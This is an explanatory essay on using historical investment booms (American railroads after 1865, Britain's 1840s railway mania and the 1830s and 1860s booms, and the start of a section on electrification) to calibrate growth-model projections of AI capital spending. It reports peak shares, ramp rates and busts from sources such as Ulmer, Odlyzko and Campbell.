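# What Past Investment Booms Imply for the Pace of AI Spending

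## How can past investment booms be used to calibrate models of AI spending?

An investment boom is a rapid rise in real spending on a technology. Railways set off such booms in the nineteenth century, electric power and fiber-optic cable did in the twentieth, and artificial intelligence (AI) is doing so now. The spending is capital expenditure (capex), a firm's spending on long-lived assets such as track, cable, buildings or chips. Most AI capex buys compute, meaning the hardware that trains and runs AI systems, or the calculations it performs. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) put the capex of the five "hyperscalers", the largest data-center operators (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle), at more than $400 billion in 2025, up from about $97 billion in 2020.

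Economists use growth models to project how far AI spending could rise, and some projections reach a tenth of world output or more within a few years. GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, is one source of such projections. AI's record is too short to test them, but older booms have longer records that economists can use for calibration, which means setting a model's parameters so that it agrees with observed facts. A single boom can yield very different numbers depending on how an economist measures it. For example, writers on AI put investment in American railroads after the Civil War at both 2.4% and 6% of gross domestic product (GDP).

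### How a growth model decides what to spend on compute

In models of this kind, an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary investment such as factories and houses, and compute. The planner's goal is to make people as well off as possible over time. Consumption benefits people immediately, while compute benefits them later because, in the model, more of it lets AI do more of the work that people now do, which raises output.

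Write *X* for this year's spending on compute and *K* for the capital stock, the accumulated value of the compute still in use. The stock then changes according to

next year's *K* = (1 − δ) × *K* + *X*

where δ is the depreciation rate, the fraction of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The planner keeps raising *X* until the last dollar of compute is worth no more than the same dollar put to another use. Suppose that an extra dollar of compute raises next year's output by 60 cents and loses 30 cents of its value. It has earned 30%. If the planner can get only 8% elsewhere, compute is a bargain, and the planner shifts more output into it, and then more again, until either the return on compute has dropped to 8% or people have given up so much consumption that they would rather stop. When the assumed return on AI is high and falls slowly, this can take a large part of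 the economy's output. Nothing in the setup so far stops the shift from happening in a single year.

Modelers slow investment down with an adjustment cost, the extra cost of expanding a capital stock quickly instead of slowly. Chip factories have queues, grid connections take years, and electricians can charge more when demand surges. Modelers often write the total extra cost as (φ/2) × *X*²/*K*, where *X* is investment, *K* is the existing capital stock, and φ is a number they choose. The last dollar's worth of compute then costs 1 + φ*X*/*K* dollars to install. With φ = 2, a planner who adds half of the existing stock in one year pays two dollars for that last dollar's worth, one for the hardware and one in adjustment costs. Raising φ slows the modeled build-up, from a sudden jump when φ is near zero to a climb over decades when it is high.

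The predicted path depends heavily on two poorly known inputs, the return on compute and the cost of haste. Wachter and Wachter (2026) describe views of the return that hardly overlap. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.7 percentage points to total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) over ten years, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, envisions the industry spending trillions of dollars a year on infrastructure before the end of the decade. There is even less evidence on the cost of haste, because no economy has yet tried to put a tenth of its output into compute. The predicted path therefore needs to be checked against outside evidence, such as past investment booms. If earlier investors, who also believed they were building the future, never raised their spending by more than a certain amount per year, then a model in which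 spending rises ten times faster needs justification.

A slow rise in investment during a past boom might mean that building fast was expensive, or that investors expected modest returns and saw no reason to hurry. Spending data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction from a forecaster. They take observed AI investment as given, assume that the last dollar invested just breaks even, and solve for the productivity gain that investors must expect, which is a factor of roughly 2.7 in the near term. The same method applied to a past boom would attribute its pace to expectations. A modeler who attributes it to adjustment costs instead is making an assumption and should say so.

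### What to take from each boom

The basic measure is the investment share, which is one year's gross investment in a technology divided by that year's GDP. Four quantities describe how it changes over time.

- The peak share is the highest investment share in any single year of the boom. It gives a model a ceiling to explain or to break.
- The ramp rate is how fast the share rises, in percentage points of GDP per year. It bears most directly on φ.
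- The years from take-off to peak run from the last low year before the sustained rise to the year of the peak share. A boom can have a steep ramp and still stop early.
- The depth and length of the fall are the percentage drop in spending from peak to trough, the years this takes, and the years until spending regains its old peak. A model whose planner foresees everything has no reason to produce a bust, so this part of the record usually has to be added by hand.

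None of the four involves share prices. A mania here means an investment boom accompanied by intense speculation in the shares that finance it, and it is easy to confuse the speculation with the boom. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) makes the same distinction between a bubble in asset prices, where hopes of further gains push prices above underlying value, and overbuilding in the real economy, where firms race to install capacity that nobody needs yet. The two typically occur together but need not be equally strong. A growth model of the GATE type tracks only overbuilding, because it allocates output rather than paper wealth.

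Stock markets were small in the 1870s, and bonds financed more than three-quarters of American railroad construction, according to Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, an essay drawn from his research for a book on the period. Someone looking for a mania in railroad shares would have missed most of the financing. The bust (the fall in investment, asset prices or both after a boom's peak) came through the bond market.

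### Where the 6% comes from

In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh reported that US railroad investment averaged about 2.4% of GDP between 1865 and 1890. He compared this with a projected average of 2.8% for AI over 2025–2032 and concluded that AI would exceed the railroads. A widely copied comparison gives a railroad figure far above anything AI has reached. For instance, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2025), in *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?*, ranked large American spending programs by spending in their peak year and listed railroads at 6.0% of GDP in 1870.

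Tunguz assumed a US GDP of $35.4 trillion in 2030. A model that caps AI investment at 2.4% of GDP would allow about $850 billion that year, while a 6% cap would allow $2.1 trillion.

Tunguz credited the 6% figure, by way of an investment firm's web page, to Ulmer (1960), *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities*, a statistical study for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Ulmer's tables give yearly spending in dollars. Justin Fox later divided that spending by historical GDP estimates from the website MeasuringWorth, in an October 2025 Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives reprinted. He found a share "approaching 6%" near the start of the 1870s, which became 6.0% in later retellings.

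The analyst Paul Kedrosky used the number before Fox, who quoted him as putting railroads at 6% of GDP and AI at 1.2%. In a July 2025 post, which the programmer Willison (2025) excerpted on his blog, Kedrosky put AI capex at around 20% of the railroad peak as a share of GDP, which is the ratio of those two numbers. Kedrosky names no source in that passage. He may have used Ulmer too, since Fox's independent calculation gave the same figure, but this is a guess.

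The 2.4% and 6% figures for railroad capex as a share of GDP can both be right, because the first is an average over two decades that include two slumps and the second is the peak from one very good year. In the series Fox's column uses, railroad capex averaged 2.4% of GDP over the 1870s and 1880s, came close to 6% at the beginning of that period, and fell to 0.3% in the depression after 1893. Ahamed gives similar figures, with an average of roughly 2.5% and a peak of nearly 5%. Van Nieuwerburgh's 2.4% is also an average, but he gives no source beside it and his period starts five years before Ulmer's data do, so he may have reached it another way.

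People sometimes confuse a boom's average with its peak. Van Nieuwerburgh's 2.8% for AI is larger than the railroad boom's average and about half of its peak, but Columbia Business School's summary of his work for a general audience described it as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak".

### How solid the peak is

The remaining disagreement, over whether the peak was 5% or 6% of GDP, comes mostly from different estimates of GDP. Ulmer's highest figure for the early boom is $420 million, in 1871. Ahamed's $400 million at "nearly 5%" implies a GDP of a little over $8 billion. Ulmer's $420 million would be slightly more than 5% of that, and would be close to 6% if GDP were nearer to $7 billion. Estimates of American output in 1871 are reconstructions, so a gap of this size is not surprising. Tunguz's date looks like a mistake, since Ulmer's figure for 1870 is only $380 million, and GDP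 would have to be $6.3 billion for that to be 6%.

The numerator is less certain than any of these writers acknowledge. Ulmer had no national total of railroad capital spending for the years before 1912. He collected company accounts from state railroad commissions for scattered years and scaled them up to the whole industry. He estimated the other years by multiplying the miles of track added by an index of construction costs and by a ratio of spending to track from the sampled years. His earliest sample is for the fiscal year ending in June 1873, and the companies in it held 23% of the industry's assets. He applied the 1873 ratio unchanged to 1870, 1871 and 1872. The peak is therefore an estimate based on new track, which assumes that a mile added in 1871 took as much capital as a mile added in 1873, apart from general cost changes.

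That ratio was a quarter lower in the next sample, for 1877, and by 1887 it had fallen to about half its 1873 level. Applying the 1877 ratio to the track of 1871 would cut the $420 million to about $315 million, and the peak share to about 4% or 4.5%. This lower estimate is not necessarily better, because 1877 was a slump year and 1873 is closer to 1871.

 A fair reading is a peak of about 5% of GDP, give or take a point.

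Ulmer called year-to-year changes before 1910 "rough approximations" and tested his method on 1912–1928, when the government had published actual spending. His annual estimates, which used track mileage to fill the gaps, were off by 12% on average and by 46% in the worst year, and they got the direction of change wrong in seven years out of sixteen. Nine-year moving averages of the same estimates were off by 8.6% on average and always moved in the right direction. He used only such averages for the analysis in the body of his book, but the popular 6% figure comes from the annual estimates, which he trusted least.

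### Other ways of measuring the same boom

Averages also have a weakness because they depend on the window chosen. Van Nieuwerburgh's September 2026 draft raises the projected AI average to 3.63% of GDP for 2025–2032, eight years that include a buildout but no slump. His railroad window covers 26 years, including several bad ones. The first eight years of Ulmer's series, 1870 to 1877, average $239 million a year, or about 3% of an $8 billion economy, even though more than half of those years were part of the bust. The average for 1870–1872 alone is close to 5%. When the windows are more alike, AI's projected lead over the railroads shrinks or disappears.

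Ranking the booms by cumulative spending reverses the order. Spending 2.4% of GDP a year for 26 years adds up to about 62% of one year's GDP, while spending 3.63% a year for eight years adds up to 29%. The right measure depends on the parameter being modeled. The ramp and the peak give some indication of how fast an economy can redirect its builders and savings. The cumulative total is more useful for estimating how large a network investors eventually thought worth having, but it helps little with speed.

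Some writers measure a boom's spending as a share of total investment instead of GDP. In a December 2025 interview, *Talking With Paul Kedrosky* (Krugman 2025), Kedrosky put AI at "probably around 14%" of nonresidential fixed investment, which he considered not yet at the level of the railroads. The forum post *Krugman Interviews Kedrosky on AI* reproduces the exchange. The investment adviser Alhambra Partners put railroads at roughly 20% of all capital formation at one point in their boom. The two percentages are not directly comparable because all capital formation includes housing, which nonresidential fixed investment leaves out. The smaller denominator makes the AI figure higher than it would be on the railroad basis. The 20% figure is also weakly supported, since it comes from a market commentary. Share of investment is still useful for showing how much other building a boom has to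 displace. A boom worth 5% of GDP will affect an economy that invests little in total more than one that invests a lot.

Comparisons also depend on whether spending is measured against US or world output. Predictions that AI spending will reach a tenth of output often refer to world output, while the railroad figures are shares of US GDP. Alhambra Partners put AI spending at 2–2.5% of US GDP but a little over 1% of global GDP. The railroad peak would also be a smaller share of world output, so a prediction of 10% of world output is more extreme than a comparison with 5% or 6% suggests.

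### The panic of 1873 and the depth of the fall

By Ahamed's account, the American railroad network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, with many duplicate lines in thinly populated states. By the fall of 1872, barely 100 of 350 railroad companies were paying dividends. Jay Cooke, the most prominent banker in the country, had committed to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. But the Franco-Prussian War had unsettled the European markets that bought much of America's railroad debt, and by the start of 1873 he had raised only $14 million. Cooke began to put in money from his own bank, whose depositors could withdraw it at any time. On September 18, 1873, the largest New York banks announced that they would lend him no more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days, investors dumped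 railroad bonds, and construction of new lines nearly stopped. Within two years, a third of all railroad bonds had stopped paying interest.

In Ulmer's series, spending starts to fall in 1872, the year before the panic, but the figures are too rough to date the turning point to an exact year. They are better for measuring how far spending fell. Ahamed counts three railroad booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. The table tracks each one using Ulmer's gross spending at 1929 prices, which removes the effect of changing construction costs.

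| Peak year | Spending at peak ($ million) | Trough year | Spending at trough ($ million) | Fall | Old peak regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 828 | 1875 | 211 | 75% | 1881 |
| 1881 | 982 | 1885 | 347 | 65% | 1892 |
| 1893 | 1,064 | 1896 | 122 | 89% | 1909 |

Each fall took three or four years, and each recovery took far longer. Only the second boom provides a usable ramp rate, because Ulmer's data begin too late to cover the first boom's rise. Spending in current dollars rose from $114 million in 1878 to $440 million in 1881. Fox's average share of 2.4% implies a typical GDP of around $10 billion for these two decades, so spending's share of GDP rose by about one percentage point a year for three years. The true rate was probably somewhat lower if GDP grew over those years. Railroads spent more in 1881 than in 1871, but the spending was a smaller share of GDP because the economy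 had grown faster than railroad spending.

These figures are for gross investment, which is all spending on new assets. Net investment excludes spending that only replaces worn-out or obsolete assets, and it fell further in the bust, by 92% from 1871 to 1875 compared with 75% for gross investment. Replacement needs do not drop when a boom ends, so the whole fall is in spending on expansion. Across the 1870s and 1880s, about a third of railroad capex went to replacement, which would reduce an average gross share of 2.4% to a net share of about 1.6%.

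That gap is small by the standards of other technologies because railroads lasted. Ulmer used a depreciation rate of 1.54% a year for track, structures and rolling stock combined. At 20% a year, a rate chosen here only for contrast, the railroads of 1871 would have needed $766 million just to replace what wore out, nearly twice what they actually spent in total. A modeler who applies a gross railroad share to a short-lived asset is therefore allowing for much less growth in the capital stock than the railroads got from the same share. Even with their slow depreciation, the railroads eventually spent too little to replace what wore out. From 1895 through 1898, they spent $247 million on new assets while $516 million worth wore out.

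## How fast did British railway investment rise in the 1840s, and how did it end?

British railway investment rose from about 1% of GDP in 1844 to a little over 7% in 1847, then fell below 2% by 1851. American railroad investment after the Civil War peaked lower, at around 5% of GDP. The British rise was also about twice as fast as the rise in the one American boom with a usable record.

The Railway Mania of the 1840s was the second of three British railway booms, after a smaller one in the 1830s and before another in the 1860s. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, the mathematician Odlyzko (2010) compiled yearly figures for the first two booms from the work of economic historians.

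### From prospectus to track

A railway began with its promoters. Some were merchants and landowners who had wanted a line for years, and others were lawyers short of work who drew a route on a map. They registered a provisional company and advertised in newspapers for the public to apply for shares. Nearly all the money came from individuals, since Britain had no investment banks to underwrite the shares and no pension funds to buy them.

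Investors paid for shares in instalments. The first payment on a £50 share, called the deposit, might be £2, which went on surveys and lawyers. The other £48 was due later from whoever then held the share. With £100, a speculator could take on 50 shares and a commitment of £2,500, and a £2 rise in the share price would double the money. Companies tried to turn away such applicants, known as "stags", because these speculators could not pay the rest.

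Each railway then needed its own act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, and Parliament required long hearings before granting one. Promoters had to submit their plans by November 30. Committees examined the route, cost and expected revenue during the following session, which usually ran from February to July or August, and they often approved railways late in the session.

Once a company had its act, the shareholders elected directors, who bought land, signed contracts and began to issue "calls", which were demands for a few pounds per share every few months until the holder had paid the full £50. Construction usually started about a year after approval and took several years. Costs nearly always ran over, and the directors then went back to Parliament for permission to raise more money.

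### The rise in numbers

The table shows how many miles of new line Parliament authorized and how much companies spent. The investment share in the last column uses Odlyzko's figures for both spending and GDP. Dashes mark years without a mileage figure.

| Year | Miles authorized | Railway investment (£ million) | GDP (£ million) | Investment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 459 | 1.0% |
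| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 506 | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 537 | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 580 | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 604 | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 580 | 5.7% |
| 1849 | – | 24.8 | 588 | 4.2% |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 534 | 2.5% |
| 1851 | – | 9.9 | 565 | 1.8% |
| 1852 | – | 9.7 | 572 | 1.7% |

The share rose by 6.3 percentage points from 1844 to 1847, an average of 2.1 points a year. It rose fastest in 1846, by 2.7 points.

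Odlyzko also gives the total capital invested in railways up to each year, which allows a rough check. That total grew by £10 million in 1844, £11 million in 1845, £38 million in 1846, £41 million in 1847 and £37 million in 1848. By this measure, the share peaked at 6.8% after rising by an average of 1.6 points a year from 1844, with most of the rise in 1846. The two series differ in timing, probably because companies did not always spend money in the year they raised it. Both series fit a peak of about 7% and a rise of 1.5 to 2 points a year.

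In 1847 the railways spent nearly as much as the national government's whole budget of about £50 million. They accounted for half of all fixed investment in the country, up from a sixth in 1844. Other investment also rose, from £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847. These totals are weak evidence, since Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls the estimates of total investment "just educated guesses". But they suggest that most of the resources for the railways did not come from other building. Britain was just coming out of the depression of 1837 to 1843, so some of the labor and savings were presumably idle when the boom began.

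People disagreed at the time about how much Britain could afford to spend on railways each year. *The Times*, the *Economist* and the merchant and politician James Morrison thought £20 million was prudent, or £30 million at a stretch, which would have been 3.5% to 5% of GDP. George Hudson, the promoter whom newspapers called the Railway King, thought the country could afford £70 million, or 12%. Spending peaked above the skeptics' limit, which proved too low, but never reached Hudson's figure, so his estimate went untested.

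Growth models require an estimate of how much haste adds to costs, but the railway overruns of the 1840s are a poor measure of this. Construction in that decade cost about 50% more than estimated, while in the slower boom of the 1830s it cost about double the estimates. Engineers and promoters also left predictable expenses out of their figures to win over investors and Parliament.

### Why spending peaked two years after share prices

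In *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, Campbell (2010) built a weekly index of the shares of established railways. The index peaked on August 8, 1845, and railway investment peaked in 1847.

The parliamentary timetable explains most of the gap between the peak in share prices and the peak in spending. When share prices peaked in 1845, promoters were still preparing about 800 plans to submit that November. Parliament dealt with these in 1846 and authorized more miles than in any other year. Work took about another year to begin, so the heaviest spending on those lines could hardly have come before 1847.

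Shareholders kept paying the instalments due on their shares even as the shares lost value. They did so partly because a company could sue those who didn't pay, and partly because a half-built railway earned nothing. Suppose a line was expected to cost £20,000 a mile and earn £2,000 a mile each year, a 10% return. After the company has spent £14,000 a mile, the shareholders learn that the line will earn only £600. That is 3% of the full cost, and nobody would have started the line for that. But finishing it takes only another £6,000 a mile, so the £600 a year is a 10% return on the money still to be spent.

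Railway investment in 1850 was £13.1 million, still higher than in any year before 1845. The earlier record was £11 million, in 1839. By 1850 shareholders were thoroughly disillusioned, and Parliament authorized only eight miles of new line that year, but investment remained high because the money was going into lines that Parliament had approved years before.

Railway shares had also slumped after the boom of the 1830s, while companies were calling on shareholders to pay further instalments on their shares, and had recovered once the lines opened. Many people therefore blamed the fall after 1845 on similar calls and expected prices to recover when construction ended.

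Even a financial crisis did little to slow construction. Britain's banking system nearly collapsed in the fall of 1847, which many blamed partly on the railways' demand for money. The government ended the panic by telling the Bank of England to break the law and lend freely. Railway companies still spent £33 million in 1848. A growth model in which the planner can stop investing as soon as expected returns fall would have predicted a peak before 1847 and a much steeper decline.

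### How the boom ended

British railway investment fell by 70% between 1847 and 1850, and by 78% by 1852. That is about as deep as the American fall after 1871, which reached 75% in four years. After 1852 British investment settled at between £9 million and £13 million a year. By 1860, the last year in Odlyzko's table, it had not come close to its peak, even though GDP had grown by a quarter.

Share prices fell less than spending did, but they took longer to fall than to rise. Campbell's index stood at 1,000 in January 1843, peaked at 1,718 and ended 1850 at 727, 58% below the peak. An older index that Odlyzko uses fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Prices fell in stages rather than in a single crash. Campbell's index lost 18.5% by the end of November 1845, held steady through 1846 and then declined for years. Charlotte Brontë, who had invested with her sisters, wrote in 1849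 that her £50 shares had once stood at £120 and were down to £20.

Dividends followed a similar path with a delay. In Campbell's sample of established railways, they rose from 4.3% of the capital shareholders had paid in at the start of 1843 to 7.2% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. Someone who bought these shares in January 1843 and held them for eight years earned about 6% in total, including dividends and price changes. The same money in large non-railway companies would have earned about 51%.

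Ordinary shares across the British railway industry paid an average of 1.83% in 1850, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024). Government bonds, which carried far less risk, paid 3% or slightly more. Railway bonds and preference shares, which collect a fixed payment before ordinary shareholders receive anything, still paid about 5%, so the losses fell on ordinary shareholders.

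Three errors combined to produce these results, and none would have done as much damage alone. Construction cost 50% more than planned, running costs took about half of revenue instead of the expected 40%, and revenue was 30% to 40% below forecast. For example, a line that was expected to cost £100 and bring in £11.70 a year, with £7 in profit, would instead have cost £150 and brought in about £7.60, with £3.80 in profit. Its return would have been 2.5% instead of 7%.

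Railway companies left many of the authorized lines unbuilt. Odlyzko writes that they had built about 60% of almost 12,000 authorized miles by 1852, but his total seems to include the 2,000 miles that were open before the boom. Parliament approved about 9,770 miles from 1844 to 1848, and the network grew by about 5,300 miles between the end of 1843 and 1852. By that count, companies built only a little over half of the mileage approved during the boom. They revived some of the unbuilt routes decades later.

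The lines that did open stayed open, and hardly any company went bankrupt. The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,600 in 1850. Odlyzko thinks Britain as a whole quite likely benefited, because the gains to passengers and shippers outweighed the shareholders' losses.

### Did the revenue forecasts give the losses away?

Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 investors had enough public information to know that the new lines would disappoint on average. He bases this on the work of the "traffic takers", specialists who forecast revenue for the parliamentary hearings.

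They estimated passenger traffic by posting observers beside the roads day and night for two weeks to count stagecoaches. They assumed ten passengers in a four-horse coach and eight in a two-horse coach, then doubled the total because they expected a railway to attract people who had not traveled before. In England they usually assumed that each passenger would pay two pence a mile, at 240 pence to the pound. For goods, they counted what already moved by road and assumed no growth.

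Revenue forecasts had worked well in the 1830s. The historian M. C. Reed compared the 1836 forecasts for six railways with their results in 1843. The lines had cost 204% of the estimate. Their revenue was 80% of the forecast, and Odlyzko calculates that two more years of growth brought it to within 5% or 10%. The accuracy was partly luck, because some errors offset others. On the line between Edinburgh and Glasgow in early 1843, there were 50% more passengers than forecast, but they paid 35% less per mile and made trips 20% shorter. Multiplied together, these differences imply passenger revenue of about four-fifths of the forecast, and growth closed that gap by 1845.

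In the 1840s, both promoters and skeptics of the railways often said that traffic had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations", though this was true only of passenger numbers, not of the revenue from them. The claim led investors to treat the official forecasts of about a 7% return on capital for the new lines as a safe minimum. Many hoped for 10%, which a few of the best lines were paying.

Odlyzko estimates that investors expected the total capital in railways to reach £200 million to £400 million by about 1850. A 10% return on that required £20 million to £40 million in annual profit. If running costs took a third of revenue, the railways needed £30 million to £60 million a year from their customers, compared with the £6 million they took in during 1845. £60 million was about a tenth of GDP.

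The lower end of this range is much firmer than the upper end. Companies had already invested £71 million in open lines, and Parliament had approved £51 million in share capital for lines under construction. Parliament approved another £95 million in the 1846 session, bringing the total to £217 million before any cost overruns. The upper end, £400 million, depends on how much of the enthusiasts' talk investors took seriously.

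The traffic takers' own method could not produce revenue on this scale. Stagecoaches paid tax according to their licensed capacity, so official records showed how much coach travel there was. A well-known statistical work had used them to estimate that coaches in 1834 offered 597 million passenger-miles and ran about 60% full, which gives 358 million passenger-miles of actual travel. The rest is arithmetic:

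358 million × 2 (for the growth in travel) × 2 pence ÷ 240 = about £6 million a year

This covers the whole country apart from some Scottish and Irish routes, and Odlyzko judges that adding Scotland would roughly offset leaving out roads with no planned railway. In 1845 railways earned 56 pence from goods for every 100 pence from passengers. Including goods at that ratio adds about £3 million, which puts the ceiling at about £9 million. But the forecasts for the separate lines, together with the revenue of existing railways, added up to at least £24 million. The most likely explanation is that several planned railways each counted the same coach passengers.

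However, the railways took in £14.4 million in 1851, far more than the supposed ceiling, even though the network was smaller than assumed. The method left out continuing economic growth, and freight in particular grew much faster than it allowed. Odlyzko acknowledges this, and claims only that the gap between £9 million and £24 million should have made investors suspicious, not that £9 million was a good forecast. That seems fair, although an investor who had trusted the ceiling would also have been badly wrong.

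Dionysius Lardner, a popular writer on science, came close to this argument in a long survey of railways published in the *Edinburgh Review* in October 1846. He noted that existing lines needed annual revenue of £3,000 a mile to earn an average profit of 5%. For 9,000 miles of railway to do as well, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on them, and the number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. But he said he had no space to pursue the subject. The better-known critics did not raise the problem. They worried that railways would deprive other industries of capital, and Morrison complained that railway profits would be too high, which gave investors little reason to sell.

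Odlyzko considers the evidence conclusive only from mid-1846, almost a year after share prices peaked. He thinks the case for mid-1845 is weaker because investors had not yet committed to so much building. His evidence therefore counts less against the people who bought shares at the peak than against those who kept building, who spent another £115 million from 1847 to 1850.

### Did share prices follow dividends?

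Campbell disputes the claim of irrationality with evidence from share prices. If investors had lost their heads over railways, he reasons, they should have paid more for a railway share than for a share in a bank, dock or canal company with similar prospects. He collected prices and dividends for established railways, 41 of which had dividend data at the start of 1843, and for the 20 largest companies in other industries. For each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, he estimated an equation of this form:

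*P*/*Z* = *a* + *b*(*D*/*Z*) + *cR* + *dB* + *eS*

*P* is the share price, *D* is the dividend, and *Z* is the amount shareholders had paid in per share. *R* is 1 for a railway and 0 for any other company. *B* and *S* represent risk. *B* measures how strongly the share moved with the market, and *S* is the company's size. The important number is *c*, the extra price investors paid for a share just because the company was a railway.

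With only current dividends in the equation, railways look overpriced in 31 of the 417 weeks. In a second version, which explains the dividend as a percentage of the price, they look overpriced in 110. In both versions, the overpricing disappeared when Campbell added the changes in dividends that companies made over the next two years. Railway shares were expensive in 1845 because dividends were about to rise, which they did until July 1847. Share prices started falling almost exactly two years before dividends did.

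But the result depends on how far ahead investors are assumed to look. When Campbell included five years of dividend changes, between 9 and 17 weeks of overpricing reappeared. He takes this to mean that investors forecast the near future well but the more distant future badly. A later version of the work, *Myopic rationality in a Mania* (Campbell 2012), describes them as short-sighted but rational given what they expected.

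This leaves much of Odlyzko's argument intact. A railway share is a claim on decades of dividends, so an investor who is right about the next two years but wrong about the following three can still lose more than half the money. Campbell shows that prices were consistent with one another and with short-term prospects, but not that the longer-term expectations behind them, which Odlyzko criticizes, were sensible.

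The dividends may also have been misleading. Companies recorded spending on new branches in separate accounts, so it did not reduce dividends on the older shares until the branches opened. Odlyzko cites one set of accounting estimates in which the return on all railway equity fell from 5.07% in 1844 to 4.67% in 1845, and further after that, while dividends were still rising. Some dividends were also fraudulent, but Campbell still found no overpricing during the boom after excluding four railways accused of fraud.

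His sample matters even more, because it contains only railways that were already operating in 1843 and the companies that later absorbed them. It omits the new companies that Parliament authorized from 1844 to 1846, which had no dividends to study, except where an older company took them over. The new companies' lines accounted for most of the new mileage and had the worst results. A shareholders' committee investigating the finances of the York and North Midland Railway found that lines authorized before 1845 earned 7.65%, those from 1845 earned 4.15%, and those from 1846 earned 0.07%.

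Another theory attributes the rise and fall of share prices to changes in risk. While a new technology is small, its failure would hurt only the people who own it. Once large-scale adoption becomes likely, its fortunes affect the whole economy, so investors can no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money around, and share prices fall even though nobody has made a mistake. Campbell and Turner (2010) tested this idea in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’* using a daily share index they built for 1843–1850, and found little evidence for it. Overall, this research supports the view that investors in established lines paid close attention to dividends, but it gives much less reason to think that they, or the backers of the new lines, had good grounds for the investment of 1846 and 1847.

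### The boom of the 1830s

The previous railway boom, in the 1830s, was profitable, so any rule that would have warned investors off railways in 1845 should also be tested on that boom. Parliament authorized 956 miles in 1836 and 544 in 1837, when only 540 miles were in service. After a financial panic in 1837, authorizations fell to 49 miles in 1838. Spending again continued after the excitement had gone. It rose from 0.3% of GDP in 1835 to 2.1% in 1838, a ramp rate of about 0.6 percentage points a year, and stayed close to 2% through 1840 despite a depression and high interest rates. It had fallen to 1% by 1843.

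This looked like a disaster to anyone following share prices. In January 1840, shareholders in a large group of the newer lines had paid in £18 million, and the market valued their shares at £14.9 million. Some sellers had to pay buyers to take their shares, because the buyers became liable for future calls. Shareholders who kept paying could still profit, as they did at the London and South Western Railway, which ran from London to Southampton. In June 1835 a shareholder there had paid in £10 on a £50 share that was worth £5.50. Anyone who met every call and took up every offer of new shares had paid in £95.50 by the end of 1843, nearly twice the original commitment, and held shares worth £172. The dividend for the second half of 1844 was equivalent to 9.7% a year on the money invested.

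The average return on railway equity was acceptable. Estimates put it at 4.4% for 1843 and 5.1% for 1844, when government bonds paid 3% and investors wanted at least 4% from slightly riskier shares. Promoters had promised 10% to 15%, and shareholders had waited years, but they still did better than they would have with safer investments.

Investors therefore could not have used several of the obvious warning signs to tell which of the two booms would be profitable. In both cases, before the outcome was known, critics had called the boom a mania, costs had run far over the estimates, and share prices had fallen below what investors had paid in. Campbell's comparison with other companies would not have helped an investor in 1845 either, because it relies on dividends that companies had not yet declared.

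Odlyzko's comparison of revenue with existing travel does better. Reed's six railways held about a sixth of all railway capital in 1843, so their 1836 forecasts imply revenue of roughly £6 million a year for the whole industry. That was below the £9 million ceiling and matches what the railways took in during 1845. The forecasts of 1844–1846 exceeded the same ceiling by £15 million or more. The test was still not easy to apply in 1836, because the railways of the 1830s covered less than a tenth of the mileage of the main coach roads. A cautious investor could reasonably have doubted that they would earn two-thirds of the national maximum. They did so because they connected the largest cities.

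The routes left for the later boom were weaker, because railways already joined most of the major English cities by 1843. Many of the new lines were branches or competed with existing lines. Revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848 and did not recover until 1856, after years of economic growth.

Investors correctly expected the railways to grow but overestimated how quickly they would. Enthusiasts in 1845 imagined a network of 20,000 miles or more by the early 1850s. Britain's network reached about that size only around 1914.

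### The boom of the 1860s

During the third boom, the network grew from about 10,000 miles in 1860 to about 15,000 in 1870. Odlyzko estimates that total investment in each of the 1840s and 1860s booms was 15% to 20% of one year's GDP. That looks too low for the 1840s, since the spending in his earlier tables adds up to about 27% for 1845–1850. For the 1860s, his estimate implies £135 million to £180 million. If companies spent most of that between 1862 and 1866, when they arranged most of the financing, investment averaged 3% to 4% of GDP a year. There are no reliable yearly figures for calculating a peak.

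Towns wanted railways during this boom, but investors had almost no enthusiasm for ordinary railway shares. They remembered the 1840s and would buy only bonds and preference shares, which had kept paying through the bust. Parliament limited how much a railway could borrow, but contractors, lawyers and finance houses found ways around the limits, often by having contractors organize both the construction of a line and its financing. They hid the growing debt so well that investors did not realize how risky their supposedly safe holdings had become.

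High interest rates did not stop them, because they were paying the interest with other people's money. The boom ended in May 1866, when the finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed and set off a banking panic. Railway shares dropped again in early 1867, as investors discovered how much debt some of the large companies had concealed. This time the government refused to step in, and the losses fell on many separate investors.

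## How much was invested in electrification, and why was it spread over decades?

American electric utilities never invested much more than 1% of GDP in a single year. Their investment peaked in 1924, 42 years after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, at about a seventh of the share of GDP that British railway investment reached in 1847. Even so, electric motors grew from less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899 to about 78% in 1929, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history of how manufacturers gave up steam.

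### What the 1.1% and 4% figures count

Ulmer, whose railroad series is the basis for the 6% figure for the 1870s, also estimated yearly investment by private electric utilities from 1881 to 1950. His figures cover power stations, lines and equipment, but leave out land, publicly owned plants, and the many generators that factories, hotels and streetcar companies ran for themselves.

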